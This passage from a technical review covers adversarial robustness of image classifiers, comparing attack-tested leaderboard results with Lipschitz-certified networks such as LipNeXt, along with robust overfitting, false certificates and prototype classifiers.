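RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, is the usual reference for such results. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks there for the per-pixel limit of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the 94-layer Wide ResNet by Bartoldson and colleagues as the top entry.

*MeanSparse* (2024) raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6% to 62.1% on ImageNet by modifying models after training. It adds an operation before each activation function that replaces values close to a channel's average with that average, so that small variations have no effect. The ImageNet figures use a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10.

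On ImageNet, the leading networks before this modification were trained with an adversarial training recipe by Chang Liu and colleagues, which *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) calls the state of the art. The recipe was still in use in late 2026. For the larger networks, it consists of 300 epochs of training with strong data augmentation, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). One of these networks, a vision transformer with 87 million weights, correctly classified 74.7% of unaltered images, 49.7% under AutoAttack and 52.2% under 100-step PGD. PGD alone would therefore have overstated its robustness by 2.5 points.

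None of these leading methods uses explicit Lipschitz control. Wang and colleagues trained with TRADES, whose penalty has some of the effect of a small local Lipschitz constant. MeanSparse has no finite global Lipschitz constant. For example, if it replaces every value between 1.8 and 2.2 with 2, then 2.19 becomes 2 while 2.21 stays the same. The gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.21, and it would still exceed 0.2 however close to the threshold the two values began.

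The best attack-tested accuracy therefore does not require a Lipschitz limit. We can't tell from the leaderboard whether a limit would improve these methods, because its networks differ in size, data and training time. A network trained with the penalty that Araujo and colleagues tested did worse than an early-stopped network without one, but neither was trained on generated images.

### Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant

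A more radical alternative is to drop adversarial training and build the whole network from layers with a known Lipschitz constant, usually 1. The margin then gives a guaranteed radius for each image in one pass through the network. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the stated perturbation. It is a lower limit on accuracy under the worst attack, whereas accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper limit.

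*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as two leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and each prediction requires many passes through the network. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is a form of Lipschitz control, since after a suitable transformation the vote shares have a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$ for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the original network.

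Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to two billion weights in *LipNeXt*. Each block combines operations that cannot increase distances. It multiplies the channels by orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one pixel to mix neighbouring positions, and takes the absolute value of others. The optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation instead of adding an update, so the matrix stays orthogonal. To save time, it approximates the rotation with the first few terms of a series, then corrects the accumulated error at the end of every epoch.

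The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. The last three columns are certified accuracies at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. AOL and BRONet are earlier designs with nearly or exactly orthogonal layers.

| Network and number of weights | Generated images | Unaltered | Certified, 0.14 | Certified, 0.28 | Certified, 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
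| BRONet, 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The 81.7% in the last row is not comparable with the 75.3% that MeanSparse reached under attack, because the per-pixel limit in MeanSparse's test allows perturbations up to twelve times as long.

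Euclidean results allow a closer comparison. The early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues had 71.6% robust accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.5. Without generated images, the best certified accuracy in the table is 49.0%, at the smaller radius of 0.42. Part of this difference may come from attacks that PGD missed, and part from images that are robust but lack a proof. Obtaining a guarantee currently means accepting much lower measured robustness, but better attacks cannot invalidate the guarantee.

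On ImageNet, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. BRONet had certified 40.7% at that radius with 86 million weights, but its training used generated images, which LipNeXt's did not. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million weights.

### Underfitting and overfitting under a strict limit

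Lipschitz networks can underfit or overfit. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that earlier designs often underfitted even datasets as small as CIFAR-100, and that making them larger soon stopped helping. Their own networks had enough capacity to overfit. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling the number of weights raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6 points.

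They attribute the decline to robust overfitting on a small dataset. They give no training accuracies, and the larger network might instead have traded wide margins for ordinary accuracy. But adding generated images to the 256-million-weight network's training data raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest, which supports their explanation. On CIFAR-100, where the network had more left to learn, the larger version was better at every radius even without generated images.

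Every layer of these networks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 throughout training. Even this strict limit apparently does not prevent robust overfitting in a large network, and more data still helps. Béthune and colleagues had already shown that a network with a constant of 1 can memorise random labels. Each added example also helps less as the training set grows. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy.

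### When a certificate is wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it makes errors. If power iteration underestimates a layer's norm, the guaranteed radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a more serious case in the reference code for Leino and colleagues' method. Researchers exploited flaws in the code to make it certify 98.4% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although more than 98.4% of the images had adversarial examples within that radius.

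Rounding can also make certificates false, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that even a formally verified program that calculates exactly issued false certificates, because the network it was certifying rounds. Someone who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation sizes. Murray bounds the rounding error separately and allows for it in the certificate. The issue matters for LipNeXt, which trains at low numerical precision to save time.

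### Prototype classifiers

Some classifiers come with a guarantee that small enough changes to the input can't alter the prediction, and a Lipschitz limit can extend this guarantee to a deep network. A prototype classifier assigns an input to the class of the nearest stored example, called a prototype. If the nearest prototype of the correct class is 2 away and the nearest of any other class is 6 away, no change shorter than half the difference, which is 2, can alter the prediction. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) placed such a classifier on top of a network that converts each image into a short list of features. If no change to the features shorter than $r$ can alter the prediction, and the network has a local Lipschitz constant $L$, then no change to the image shorter than $r/L$ can alter it.

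They encouraged a small constant with a penalty instead of enforcing one. For each training image $x$, they drew a random neighbour $y$ by adding noise and penalised

$$\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2^2-L^2\|x-y\|_2^2\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the network and $L$ was set to 0.032. This takes one extra pass through the network per batch, far less than a PGD attack, and they did no adversarial training.

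On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD with a per-pixel limit of 0.2, while the accuracy of every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy from 79.2% to 76.5%. The prototype classifier did better under PGD than the linear classifiers trained with the same penalty, but the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average Euclidean change of only 0.194 to fool it, with or without the penalty. Khan and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the penalty helped the linear classifiers on CIFAR-10.

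These results were measured by running attacks and are not certified. After training on CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs still violated the target, and the average ratio of output change to input change was 0.081, about 2.5 times $L$. Khan and colleagues did not use AutoAttack and ran PGD from only one random start per image.

Meeting the target on random neighbours would not have been enough anyway, because random noise rarely points in the direction where a network is steepest. Suppose a network responds to only one direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. A random change typically has $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.8%, of its length in that direction. The network could then have a slope of about 1.8 there, which an attack would find, and still show a typical ratio of 0.032 on random pairs.
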